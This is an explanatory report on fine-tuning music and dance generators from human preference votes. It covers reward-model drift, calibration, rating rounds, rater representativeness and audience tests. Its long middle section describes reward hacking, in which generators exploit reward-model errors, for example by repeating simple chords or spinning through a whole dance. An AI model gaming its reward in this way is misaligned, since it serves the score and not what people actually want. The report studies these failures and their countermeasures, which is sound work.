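Developers need new ratings to correct the reward model's mistakes, whichever starting point they use. When Kim, Lee and colleagues repeated fine-tuning for three rounds without new ratings, even TuneJury's own score fell.

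### The same raters or new ones

Keeping the same raters makes the rounds easier to compare, because a change in the votes can't be due to a change of raters. Returning raters also need no new instructions. But the reward model may learn these raters' habits, as MotionCritic partly did, and more rounds with the same people won't reveal the problem.

It is better to bring all 24 raters back for each round and use new people for the final check. The company could instead divide the raters among the rounds, with 12 in the first and six in each of the others. Everyone would still make 150 judgements, in a single sitting, but six people are too few given how much personal taste affects ratings of dance. If four of the six people in the second round happened to love ballet, the reward model would seem out of date when only the raters had changed.

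Collecting ratings in rounds also spreads out the work. At 25 seconds per judgement, each rater would spend about 31 minutes on the first 600 pairs and 16 minutes on each later set of 300, instead of 63 minutes at once.

### How reward models age

A reward model can become less accurate even if its developers never fine-tune anything, because other generators keep changing. This happened to TuneJury, whose agreement with Music Arena votes fell to about 54% in February and March 2026. Four of the 11 systems in those newer battles had not appeared in its training data.

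TuneJury's consistent errors about particular systems were only part of the cause. Kim, Lee and colleagues also found that CLAP, one of TuneJury's encoders, placed clips from one generator unusually far from those in the training data. The average gap between TuneJury's scores for the two clips in a pair fell from 1.15 on the original test pairs to 0.65 on the February and March pairs, which is consistent with the choices having become harder.

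They correct the consistent errors with a method they call anchor calibration. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts one number, an offset, from all its scores for a given generator. The chance that clip A beats clip B becomes

1 / (1 + e^−[(s(A) − c(A)) − (s(B) − c(B))]),

where s is a clip's score and c is the offset for the generator that made it. One familiar generator, the anchor, keeps an offset of zero, because only differences between offsets affect the prediction. The others get the offsets that best fit a small set of new votes, with a penalty on large values so that a few odd votes can't produce extreme corrections.

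Suppose a familiar generator's clip scores 0.5 and a new generator's clip scores 1.0. The uncorrected model gives the new clip a 62% chance of winning. If votes show that the model scores the new generator 0.8 points too high, the clip's corrected score is 0.2 and its chance of winning falls to 43%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the method on 598 of the February and March pairs, using half for fitting and half for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. Without calibration, TuneJury was right on 55.1% of pairs. Offsets fitted to 10 pairs raised this to 57.0%, 30 pairs to 58.1%, and 100 pairs to about 60%. Retraining a model from scratch with 250 new pairs also gave 57.0%, so calibration matched it with a twenty-fifth of the new votes.

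That ratio is rough, because each test used only 299 pairs and chance could move a result by several points. TuneJury's larger training set (17,554 pairs, compared with 571 older pairs plus the new ones for the retrained models) doesn't seem to explain the result, since the two were about equally accurate before seeing any new votes. A more likely reason is that calibration estimates only one number per generator, which takes far less data than training a network.

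The offsets didn't work for long. When Kim, Lee and colleagues applied offsets from 30 pairs from February and March to the April votes, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.1%. Offsets from all 598 pairs gave 64.2%, practically the same as no calibration. Fitting offsets to the April votes themselves didn't help either. They recommend the method for particular generators that the model scores inaccurately, not as a routine monthly update.

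Anchor calibration also can't help developers choose between two clips from the same generator, because it changes both scores by the same amount and leaves the gap between them the same. For the same reason, it has no effect on best-of-N selection or on fine-tuning a single generator. The dance company could use it to compare versions of its generator, but to find out which of the new version's dances people like, it has to collect more votes on them.

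### Three rounds for the dance company

The company can divide its 1,200 pairs into rounds of 600, 300 and 300, with three votes on each pair. The first round is the largest because the reward model starts with no information about enjoyment. More than three rounds would be hard to fit into 1,200 pairs, because a useful comparison between two versions of the generator takes about 100 pairs. With six rounds of 200, half of each later round would go to that comparison.

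| Round | Pairs | What raters compare | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Random pairs from the original generator | Training |
| 1 | 100 | Random pairs from the original generator, for other songs | Testing only |
| 2 | 100 | First fine-tuned version against the original | Check, then training |
| 2 | 150 | Uncertain and high-scoring pairs from the first version | Training |
| 2 | 50 | Random pairs from the first version | Testing only |
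| 3 | 100 | Second version against the best so far | Check, then training |
| 3 | 50 | Uncertain and high-scoring pairs from the second version | Training |
| 3 | 50 | Random pairs from the second version | Testing only |
| 3 | 100 | Third version against the best so far | Final check |

After each set of votes, the company refits the reward model on all its training pairs and fine-tunes again from the original generator. It has to save the last 100 pairs for checking the third version, because otherwise nobody would have checked the final generator. Twelve new raters could judge these pairs in about ten minutes each. Giving each rater another 15 minutes of instructions would add $60, but the company would learn whether the improvement extends beyond the people whose votes trained the model.

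The random test pairs show how much less accurate the reward model has become. If it was right on 70% of the original generator's pairs but only 50% of the first version's, the company should trust its scores less and strengthen the KL penalty. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so only a large drop will be clear. If the model predicts that the new version will win 90% of votes in the direct comparisons and it wins only 60%, the model overestimates the improvement.

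A new version should replace the current one only if it gets more votes on at least 60 of the 100 pairs, counting a tied pair as half. If the two versions are equally good, the new one will pass about 3% of the time. If the new version's dances would win 60% of votes on every pair, it will pass about 87% of the time. If they would win 55% of votes on every pair, it will pass only about a third of the time, so the company will miss many small improvements. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is only roughly true when the same 24 people judge them all.

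The company should stop if two versions in a row fail this test. A single failure may come from errors that the new votes will correct, so another attempt is justified. After two failures, the company should keep the best generator it has and look for the cause before buying more ratings. The raters may disagree too much for one score per dance to represent their preferences, or the reward model's encoder may not capture what they respond to. The rule mainly prevents the company from replacing a good generator with one that scores higher on the reward model but that raters don't prefer. It saves little money, since rating 300 pairs costs only about $125 in wages.

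## When the generator exploits errors in the reward model

Fine-tuning can raise a generator's score on the reward model while people come to like its output less. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. It happens because training makes any high-scoring clip more likely, whether the clip is appealing or its score is too high by mistake. Developers who select more strongly for high scores also select more of these mistakes.

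Suppose the dance company generates 32 dances for a song and keeps the one with the highest score. The dances' true appeal has a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model's errors are unrelated to appeal and also have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner will score about 2.9 points above the average dance, but half of that lead will come from the reward model's errors, even though the errors average zero across all possible dances. If the errors were half as large, 80% of the lead would reflect true appeal.

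Errors like these reduce the gain but don't make the winner worse than an average dance. For that to happen, errors must grow as scores rise. Raters might prefer dances with a few turns to dances with none, and the reward model could learn from their votes that more turns are always better. Fine-tuning would then produce a dancer who spins through the whole song. *EasyTune* describes similar failures in motion generators trained to match text. Given a prompt for a person who lifts their right foot and sets it back down, an over-trained generator might show someone lifting the foot continuously.

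### How true preference rises and falls

The first systematic account of over-optimisation came from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true preference throughout training. This would have taken too many human votes, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true preference instead. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model for a small model's score and measured how the large model's score changed.

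The true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the change in the true score was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-N selection,
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. These constants are unrelated to the weights on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute the downward bend mainly to answers unlike those the small reward model had trained on.

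The formulas also show how much is lost by stopping at the wrong point. The percentages below follow from them for any values of α and β.

| Distance d, relative to the best stopping point | Share of the best gain, best-of-N | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| Exactly right | 100% | 100% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 89% |
| Double | 0% | 61% |

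Stopping at half the best distance loses much less of the true score than going to double it, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is should stop early. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, half the distance is a quarter of the divergence. Best-of-N's divergence grows very slowly with N, so the two columns don't mean that it is more dangerous in practice. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same true score, so a developer can't infer much about one method from a divergence that is safe with the other.

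Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell less steeply. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The dance company has only 1,200 pairs, which is a concern, although a threshold for language models answering all kinds of requests may not apply to one style of dance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. The company therefore can't use its number of votes to calculate how far it can safely train.

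DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges which answers are better. Generators with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length.

All these curves are for text, with an AI model in place of human judges. No published work seems to have measured the full curve for music or dance using human judges. The closest attempt for motion, fine-tuning on MotionCritic, had mixed results. Late in training, the motions matched their requests less well, but raters still preferred them.

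### MusicRL

Cideron and colleagues over-optimised the reward fitted to the public's votes in under 2,000 steps, about a fifth of the training needed for the automatic scores. They continued training MusicRL-U to step 5,000, but chose an earlier checkpoint after checking the automatic scores and listening to the music themselves. With further training, the text-fit score could fall drastically.

The vote-based reward may have failed sooner because it was noisier. It predicted only 60% of the public's choices, so errors probably accounted for much of the difference between its scores. But the rewards also differed in scale, which affects how fast the generator changes under the same training settings.

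Training on sound quality alone raised the predicted quality to 4.6 out of 5, slightly higher than MusicRL-R's. But after about 10,000 steps, the music's scores from the reward model trained on the votes began to fall. Cideron and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimisation, and they are probably right, though the vote-based model's scores could also have been inaccurate for music so unlike the clips it was trained on. Their listening test covered only the versions of the generator they had selected, so it can't show whether later versions sounded worse.

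### TuneJury's expert iteration

Kim, Lee and colleagues published more detailed figures for a method called expert iteration, in which a generator trains on the best of its own clips. They used FluxAudio-S, a flow-matching model with 120 million parameters, to make nine clips for each of 100 prompts. They kept the 90 with the highest TuneJury scores and trained the generator on those alone for 5,000 steps. They repeated the experiment with three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the generator's weights.

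| Learning rate | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Fit to text | Prompts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | −0.262 | 1.758 | 0.092 | – |
| 0.000001 | −0.096 (+0.166) | 2.051 (+0.293) | 0.111 | 67 of 100 |
| 0.000005 | +0.107 (+0.369) | 2.041 (+0.284) | 0.120 | 73 of 100 |
| 0.00001 | +0.154 (+0.416) | 2.427 (+0.669) | 0.116 | 75 of 100 |

Distance here is the MAUVE Audio Divergence from 706 real tracks. The middle rate produced more than twice the gain of the lowest rate at almost the same distance. The highest rate added only 0.047 points to the middle rate's gain, but its increase in distance was more than twice as large.

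Kim, Lee and colleagues call this pattern reward exploitation, but they report no listening test of these clips. If TuneJury's scores were still accurate, the largest gain would mean that about 60% of listeners would prefer the new music. The greater Fréchet distance doesn't rule this out, since listeners preferred the large *MR-FlowDPO* model to its original even though its distance was more than twice as large.

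The joint rise in score and distance from the real tracks is weaker evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference than Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest. They argue that random noise wouldn't make the two rise together so consistently, but a reward for loudness could, since the generator would get louder and move away from the real tracks.

The choice of clips may have caused some of the drift. The generator trained on only 90 clips, so at least ten of the 100 prompts had no training clip. TuneJury's average scores for real music are about two points higher for the highest-scoring tags, such as folk and jazz, than for the lowest, such as industrial and experimental. Ranking all 900 clips together could therefore pull the generator towards the styles that TuneJury scores highly. Keeping the best clip for each prompt would avoid this. The test used the same 100 prompts as the training, so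 the gains may be smaller on new ones.

The team then ran two more rounds at the lowest learning rate, each starting from the previous round's generator.

| Round | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Prompts improved over the original | Average score of the 90 training clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.096 | 2.051 | 67 | 0.728 |
| 2 | −0.222 | 2.594 | 48 | 0.677 |
| 3 | −0.427 | 2.736 | 41 | 0.577 |

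By the third round, the generator's reward had fallen below the original generator's −0.262. Over-optimisation alone doesn't explain this, because it normally raises the reward. Training used 16 clips per step, so each of the 90 clips was used nearly 900 times in every round. The generator may have memorised them, including their flaws, and this damaged generator then produced the next round's clips. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the generator's output becoming less varied, but they report no measure of variety for these rounds.

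### Fine-tuning a piano generator

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) did ask listeners. They fine-tuned a small token model that writes piano music as MIDI, a list of notes with their timing and loudness. Software turned the notes into sound, and Meta's Audiobox-Aesthetics predicted how much people would enjoy the first ten seconds. The team trained the model for 200 steps with a KL penalty and a policy gradient that compares each clip's score with the average of eight clips from the same prompt. Training took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

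Fourteen people from a computer science department rated clips from the model before and after fine-tuning on a scale of 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the average rating of 4.08 by 1.22 points, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.83. The new music had more notes, fewer pauses and a wider range of loudness. Some of the original clips contained very few notes, so part of the improvement may have come from the model no longer producing nearly empty clips.

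The automatic scorer overrated the fine-tuned clips. Many scored higher than recordings of real performances, which included a Chopin waltz at 7.60 and a Mozart sonata at 6.95, but listeners gave the fine-tuned clips only about 5.3 on average. Jonason and colleagues rightly treat the high scores as a limitation of the scorer. The scores also depend on things a composer doesn't control. When the researchers played the same ten pieces with five sets of instrument samples, the average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.35 to 6.60, a gap about as large as the improvement that listeners reported.

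The team then trained for 1,000 steps, with and without the KL penalty. The scores rose further, but the clips became more alike, especially without the penalty. The listening test covered only the 200-step version, so it doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed individual clips from the longer runs less.

### Loss of variety

A generator can lose variety even if the reward model makes no mistakes, as the earlier 98–2 example showed, and an average score doesn't reveal the loss. If a generator makes the same excellent dance for every song, it could win nearly every pairwise comparison with the original, because each rater sees only one or two of its dances at a time and may miss the repetition that an audience watching ten in an evening will notice.

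*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that plays chords live to accompany a musician's melody. The generator does not know which notes come next. The researchers rewarded it for chords that fit the melody, and it learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. These scored well but were dull to play with. A KL penalty did not prevent the repetition.

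As a remedy, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's chord sequences from real ones. The generator received an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is real. If the generator keeps repeating the same chords, the discriminator learns to recognise them and the reward drops. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead, they trained it only when this extra reward had recently averaged more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. In simulations and a study with 12 expert musicians, the chords were more varied and fitted the melody better, and the musicians felt more in control. This is the best evidence in music that a countermeasure works for the people who use the system, though it comes from one task and a reward that wasn't fitted to human preferences.

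To measure variety, the dance company could generate ten dances for each of 20 songs with both the new generator and the original, convert them into features with a motion encoder, and average the distances between the 45 possible pairs for each song. If the average is lower for the new generator, its dances for each song are less varied. The company also needs to compare dances for different songs, because a generator can produce some variety within each song but repeat the same few kinds of dance for all of them.

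Kim, Lee and colleagues measured how much the clips chosen by best-of-N selection differed across prompts. When they chose the best of 32 clips by TuneJury score instead of taking a single clip, the average distance among the chosen clips rose by 39% and 66% for two generators and changed by no more than 10% for two others. Selection therefore didn't make the music for different prompts more alike. The test didn't measure how much clips for the same prompt varied.

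Jonason and colleagues used a simpler method. They drew each of 1,000 clips as a piano roll, a chart of which notes sound when, and averaged the charts. If the clips differ, the average is a blur. After long training, the average showed clear patterns because many clips played the same notes at the same moments. This method would miss a generator that played one tune in many different keys.

Another option is to sort dances into kinds and calculate the effective number of kinds. If the kinds make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the generator's output, this number is exp(−Σ p log p). A generator that makes slow and fast dances equally often has two effective kinds. With a 90–10 split it has about 1.4, and with a 98–2 split about 1.1. But broken dances can also be varied, so the company should remove the obviously broken ones before measuring.

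Features may still miss what audiences notice, so people should judge sets of dances as well as single dances. Each judgement of a set would take 105 seconds if a rater watched five ten-second dances from each of two generators and had five seconds to answer. If each of the 24 raters made five such judgements, the test would take three and a half hours of rater time in total and cost $70.

### Countermeasures and their limits

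The usual defence is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the true score depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also does little to preserve variety, as the earlier example of slow and fast dances showed.

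Early stopping requires no extra training, but developers need a measure other than the reward to decide when to stop. *EasyTune* recommends combining a KL penalty with early stopping based on validation performance. Validating on new prompts can reveal memorisation, but it can't reveal the reward model's errors if the same model does the scoring, because it will make similar errors on those prompts. Listening to output from saved copies of the generator, as Cideron and colleagues did, is slower but more reliable.

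Using several reward models makes a clip less likely to score well because of one model's error. *SCORE* (2025) tested this when selecting among generated audio clips. Selecting by production quality alone raised all Audiobox-Aesthetics scores by about 10% but text fit by only 3%. Giving quality and text fit equal weight raised both by nearly 11%. In *MR-FlowDPO*, adding production quality to a text reward worsened the small model's Fréchet distance from 1.04 to 1.99, and adding musical consistency as well reduced it only to 1.76.

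Several scores give less protection if they share errors. If the company fits five reward models to the same raters' votes with the same motion encoder, all five may overrate the same spin. Scores meant to measure different qualities can also come out nearly the same, as happened when Wang, Yang and colleagues asked the AI model Music Flamingo to rate all the qualities in their rubric at once. They had to ask about each quality individually.

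Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest adding a distance from real music, or a text-fit score, to the filter that chooses training clips, but they don't report testing this. The distance depends heavily on the features used to compute it. For MusicGen-medium, going from best-of-1 to best-of-32 selection reduced the distance from real tracks on CLAP features (0.411 to 0.372) but increased it on MERT features (3.88 to 4.60). A distance term also penalises anything unusual, including a good new style. Wu and colleagues' discriminator has the same drawback, since it rewards chords for resembling existing music.

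They also suggest mixing real recordings into the training clips, which might have prevented the collapse over three rounds. The MotionCritic fine-tuning similarly kept training on motion capture. But recordings pull the generator back towards typical material, which preference training was meant to improve on. Developers also shouldn't use the reward model to filter the recordings, because it can underrate real music. In one set of clips, people rated real music above that of all four generators, but TuneJury ranked it third of the five.

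An automatic judge that plays no part in training or selection can reveal problems that the reward doesn't show. In *SCORE*, clips selected for production quality had a higher CLAP text-fit score than unselected clips, but a separate judge of text fit scored them lower. People still have to make the final check, because such a judge may share the reward model's errors if both learned from similar data. The judge also loses its independence once developers use it to choose among many saved copies of the generator, because they will tend to pick copies that benefit from its mistakes.

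Correcting the reward model itself, which none of these measures does, requires fresh ratings each round. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d over k rounds raises the final true score by β × d × log k. The dance company's three rounds would add about 1.1 × β × d. Fresh ratings mainly help with errors on unfamiliar clips. According to the formula, they don't reduce the share of the gain lost to ordinary noise.

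### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, but people prefer the new clips less often than the scores predict | The reward model overrates some of the new clips | Collect votes on the highest-scoring clips, refit the model and train for fewer steps |
| Generated clips score higher than good real performances | The scores are outside the range where they are reliable | Cap the reward and have people judge the top clips |
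| A separate judge's score falls while the reward rises | The generator is exploiting an error, or the judge is wrong about unfamiliar clips | Have people compare copies saved before and after the fall |
| Clips fit the prompt or song less well | The reward ignores the request | Set a minimum score for fit and show raters the request |
| Clips for one song become alike, or all songs get similar clips | Loss of variety | Return to an earlier copy, then try a stronger KL penalty or a discriminator |
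| Only the distance from real recordings rises | Either a harmless change of style or early over-optimisation | Run a listening or viewing test before changing anything |
| The reward itself falls from round to round | Repeated training on a few of the generator's own clips | Restart from the original, use more clips per round and mix in real recordings |

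## Whether raters' choices reflect what audiences value

Over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model. But even when the reward model predicts its raters' choices perfectly, the generator can produce work that audiences don't value, because the raters may differ from the audience or may have judged something the audience never sees or hears. Stopping training early limits this problem, but collecting more votes of the same kind won't fix it.

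Suppose dancers make up 80% of the company's raters but only 20% of its audience, and that 75% of dancers and 40% of other people prefer dance A to dance B. A will win 68% of the raters' votes, and a perfect reward model will predict that share. But only 47% of the audience will prefer A.

### Who the raters are

The company can correct a known imbalance by weighting the votes. Here it would give each dancer's vote a weight of a quarter and every other vote a weight of four. But about five of the 24 raters would then carry 80% of the weight, and the panel would be roughly as informative as seven equally weighted raters. Recruiting a panel that resembles the audience is better, especially since weighting can correct only for traits the company has recorded.

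Members of the public supplied the votes used to train MusicRL, but experienced listeners evaluated the results. Cideron and colleagues call this difference a "population gap" and suggest measuring the improvement from the users' point of view.

The testers still preferred MusicRL-U to the original generator, so some of what the public liked also appealed to them. But the public never compared the two generators, so its preference could be stronger or weaker than the testers'.

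TuneJury's score doesn't represent any particular audience, because its four training datasets had such different raters. But 71% of the training pairs came from AIME, whose participants were all under 35. Developers with older listeners, or who make music for a different purpose, should test the score against their own listeners' preferences before training on it.

### Ten seconds of a three-minute dance

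Raters usually judge clips of 10 to 30 seconds, while an audience hears a whole song or watches a whole dance. Herremans and Roy point out that musical structure ranges from rhythms lasting less than a second to forms lasting minutes or hours, and that preferences depend on structure at all of these timescales.

A three-minute dance contains 18 ten-second passages. If the dance's score is the average of separate scores for each passage, shuffling the passages leaves it unchanged, apart from any effect of the new transitions. The score therefore can't distinguish a dance that builds to a climax from one that starts with the climax and fades. Fine-tuning could also remove passages that only work in context. A quiet opening may make a later jump more exciting, but raters comparing ten-second clips would probably prefer the jump, so the generator would learn to make every passage spectacular.

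Giving the reward model longer input doesn't help if raters still vote on excerpts. Some raters have to judge complete pieces, as SongEval's musicians did, even if the company can afford this only for the final test.

### Why TuneJury scores real music low

TuneJury's low ranking of real music, mentioned earlier, comes from the PAM clips, 100 from each of four generators and 100 of real music. People rated the real music highest for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third, below two versions of MusicGen. TuneJury did rank the four generators in the same order as people did, and a random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

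Kim, Lee and colleagues give two explanations. The first is a shortage of evidence. Only one of the four training datasets, AIME, compares real music with generated music. It does so in 2,400 of its 15,600 pairs, and the real recordings won only about 59% of those comparisons. The second is that voters respond to things other than musicality, such as genre or choice of instruments, so the votes and the musicality ratings partly measure different things.

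More comparisons with real music would fix the first problem but not the second. The second seems to matter, because under the Bradley–Terry model the 59% figure gives real music a lead of only 0.36 points over a typical generator. Even a reward model that matched these votes perfectly could therefore score the best generators above real music. AIME's listeners also heard only ten seconds of each recording, too little to judge how the music developed. Still, Kim, Lee and colleagues treat the ranking as a description rather than a statistical test, because it covers only five sources.

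### A screen and a stage

The setting matters only if it changes which piece people prefer. Raters watching on a laptop may prefer small, precise hand movements that people at the back of a theatre might not see. A jump across the stage benefits from the space around it in a theatre. In music, Herremans and Roy note that background listening, concentrated listening and dancing call for different qualities. A visitor who asked MusicLM for workout music probably judged it while sitting at a computer.

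There is little evidence of how large this effect is for dance, partly because studies have shown dance under conditions similar to the raters'. Kirsch, Drommelschmidt and Cross (2013), in *The impact of sensorimotor experience on affective evaluation of dance*, observe that most earlier studies used short, isolated clips with little costume or scenery. Their own study used a dance video game to get closer to a real performance, but the dancers were still animated figures on a screen.

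### The second hearing

People hear a song they like many times, but raters normally judge it on the first hearing. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) tested how repetition affects liking. They chose 40 instrumental excerpts of 38 to 75 seconds that the listeners didn't know, and used musicians' ratings to sort them into four levels of complexity. The listeners heard each excerpt 28 times over about four weeks. Liking rose steadily at all four levels, contrary to the theory being tested, which predicted that simple music would become boring while complex music became more enjoyable.

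First-hearing votes could bias a reward model if repeated listening increases liking more for some kinds of music than for others. *Atonal Music*, a review, suggests that repeated listening may matter even more for atonal music than for tonal music, because so much of atonal music is new and hard to remember. First-hearing votes would then put it at a disadvantage. Madison and Schiölde's study can't settle this, because they deliberately chose excerpts in familiar popular styles. They also found that the best predictor of liking was whether a listener had heard similar music before, which is another reason to expect first-hearing votes to favour familiar styles.

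Madison and Schiölde cite several studies in which liking fell or stayed the same with repeated listening, and say that falls occur mainly with single-line or synthetic music, or when listeners hear the repeats in one session. *Repetition and Aesthetic Judgment in Post-tonal Music for Large Ensemble and Orchestra* (2021) cites a review that defends the older theory, in which liking peaks at a moderate level of complexity. A rater who judges 150 pairs from one generator in an afternoon hears a lot of similar material, and may come to dislike a feature that an audience would enjoy once or twice.

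Practising a dance may increase people's enjoyment of it more than watching it repeatedly. Kirsch and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups for four days. One group practised two dances of about two and a half minutes, another watched each dance eight times, and the third only heard the music. Those who practised enjoyed short clips of the dances more afterwards, but the ratings of those who watched didn't rise. *Dance experience sculpts aesthetic perception and related brain circuits* (2015) also reports that liking increased with the amount and kind of experience people had of a dance.

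*Aesthetic evaluation of body movements shaped by embodied and arts experience* (2024) mentions two studies in which non-dancers preferred movements that were harder to reproduce, so the link between practice and liking isn't simple. Even so, the company has reason to be careful about asking its own dancers to judge work they have rehearsed, because rehearsal may have made them like it more than an audience would.

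### Whether there is a fixed audience value to match

One objection to this line of criticism is that audiences have no settled preference that raters could misrepresent. The best-known evidence is the Music Lab experiment. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

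The eight worlds produced different hits. In the first version of the experiment, songs appeared in random order. In the second, they were ranked by downloads, which made the download counts more prominent. Showing the counts made popularity more unequal and less predictable in both versions, and the effect was stronger in the second. The songs that people liked best without seeing counts never did very badly, and the songs they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conjecture that experts fail to predict hits because markets don't simply add up people's existing preferences.

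Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reply by separating the choice of which song to hear from the decision to download it. In their analysis of the same data, other people's download counts affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If that is right, the worlds had different hits because participants had heard different songs, and their liking for what they heard was fairly stable.

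In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that popularity also tends to correct itself. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking with that of people who saw no download counts. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first version of the experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 he would expect without social influence. In the second, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the expected 0.75.

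In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harsher test by inverting the songs' popularity ranking partway through the experiment. They found that false popularity became real for most songs. Van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that whenever the inversion had favoured the worse song of a pair, the better one then recovered some of its popularity. He also ran an experiment in which people chose between two options, and the option that people preferred when choosing independently ended up ahead in every trial.

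The two replies differ about the long run. When Krumme and colleagues simulated 100,000 listens in the second version, the worlds remained almost as different as before. The number of options may explain the disagreement, because someone choosing between two options considers both, while someone facing 48 songs may never try the best one. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, also reports an experiment showing that social influence doesn't have to make success unpredictable.

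The objection therefore applies more to popularity as a target than to liking. Play counts and ticket sales partly reflect luck and placement, so a reward model trained on them would learn those too. Votes from people who have watched both dances and can't see anyone else's choice are a much safer target. But Music Lab's participants saw other people's choices only as numbers on a screen. In a theatre, applause or laughter may change how much people enjoy a dance while they watch it, and people who rate dances alone can't report enjoyment that arises only in a crowd.

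Tastes also change over time and differ between cultures, as Herremans and Roy emphasise. This makes an audience's preference harder to measure, but some answers are still better than others, and the company can ask what this season's audience prefers.

### Training on one artist's judgement

The company could train on its choreographer's choices instead of trying to find raters who represent the public. The votes would then come from the person whose taste the generator is meant to follow. The choreographer can also judge a passage by what it will contribute to the whole work, and may recognise a good idea that audiences need several viewings to enjoy.

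One person's votes are also easier to learn from. In the earlier example, if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a single vote matches their true preference about 89% of the time. If the audience splits 72 to 28, a majority of three random votes matches the audience's favourite only 81% of the time. The choreographer could judge all 1,200 pairs once in a little over eight hours, while using three raters per pair would take 25 hours of rating time.

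There is also a cultural argument for each company to train on a different artist. Audiences could then choose among the results, whereas generators trained on a broad public's votes will all tend towards the same widely acceptable style.

However, an artist can be wrong about an audience. In the small study by Orgs and colleagues, novices tended to enjoy the choreographer's work less where he rated it more highly. One person's standards may also drift during eight hours of judging, and a generator that copies an artist's past choices could make it easier to repeat old work than to find something new. Cideron and colleagues mention adapting models to specific users as future work, but there seems to be no published comparison of music or dance generators trained on an artist's feedback with those trained on the public's.

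For a company known for one choreographer, the choreographer's judgement is the better training target, because audiences come for that person's taste. The company should still test whether audiences want to watch the finished dances, even if they disagree with some of the choreographer's choices.

### A test with a real audience

Whichever votes the company trains on, the final test should compare complete dances from the fine-tuned generator and the original. The viewers should be ticket buyers who have never rated a clip, and they shouldn't know which generator made which dance. For each song, the company should use the first dance each generator produces. Viewers should answer "Which would you rather see again?" privately, before anyone talks or claps.

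Suppose 60% of choices would favour the fine-tuned generator. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, the company needs about

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1]² = 194

independent choices. With 100, it would detect the preference only about half the time.

But the choices aren't independent when people watch the same pair. If two viewers agree on 60% of pairs, their votes on a pair have a correlation of about 0.2, which multiplies the number of votes required by 1 + 0.2 × (votes per pair − 1). If 200 people in a theatre vote on one pair, they provide about as much information about the two generators as five independent votes. Knowing which of those two dances people prefer reveals very little about what either generator will make next.

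The company therefore needs many pairs and small audiences. It could invite 80 people in 16 groups of five and show each group five pairs that no other group sees, which gives 80 pairs and 400 votes. If one viewer's choices on different pairs have a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 2, so the 400 votes carry as much information as 200 independent ones. Each session takes about 35 minutes, including five minutes of instructions. Paying the viewers $20 an hour would cost about $940, more than the original ratings cost.

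Human dancers can't reasonably learn 160 three-minute dances for a test, since that is eight hours of choreography. The company could instead project life-size figures in the theatre, then have dancers perform two or three of the pairs. These performances would reveal only a large effect of the setting, such as an audience clearly rejecting a dance that everyone liked on the screen.

The viewers could also judge ten pairs of ten-second clips before the full dances, which would add about four minutes per viewer. Suppose the company's original raters prefer the fine-tuned generator's clips.

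| New viewers, short clips | New viewers, full dances | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer fine-tuned | Prefer fine-tuned | None found |
| Prefer fine-tuned | No preference, or prefer original | The clips leave out something that matters in a whole dance |
| No preference, or prefer original | No preference, or prefer original | The raters' tastes differ from the audience's |

If the original raters don't prefer the new clips either, the company should look for errors in the reward model before blaming its choice of raters.

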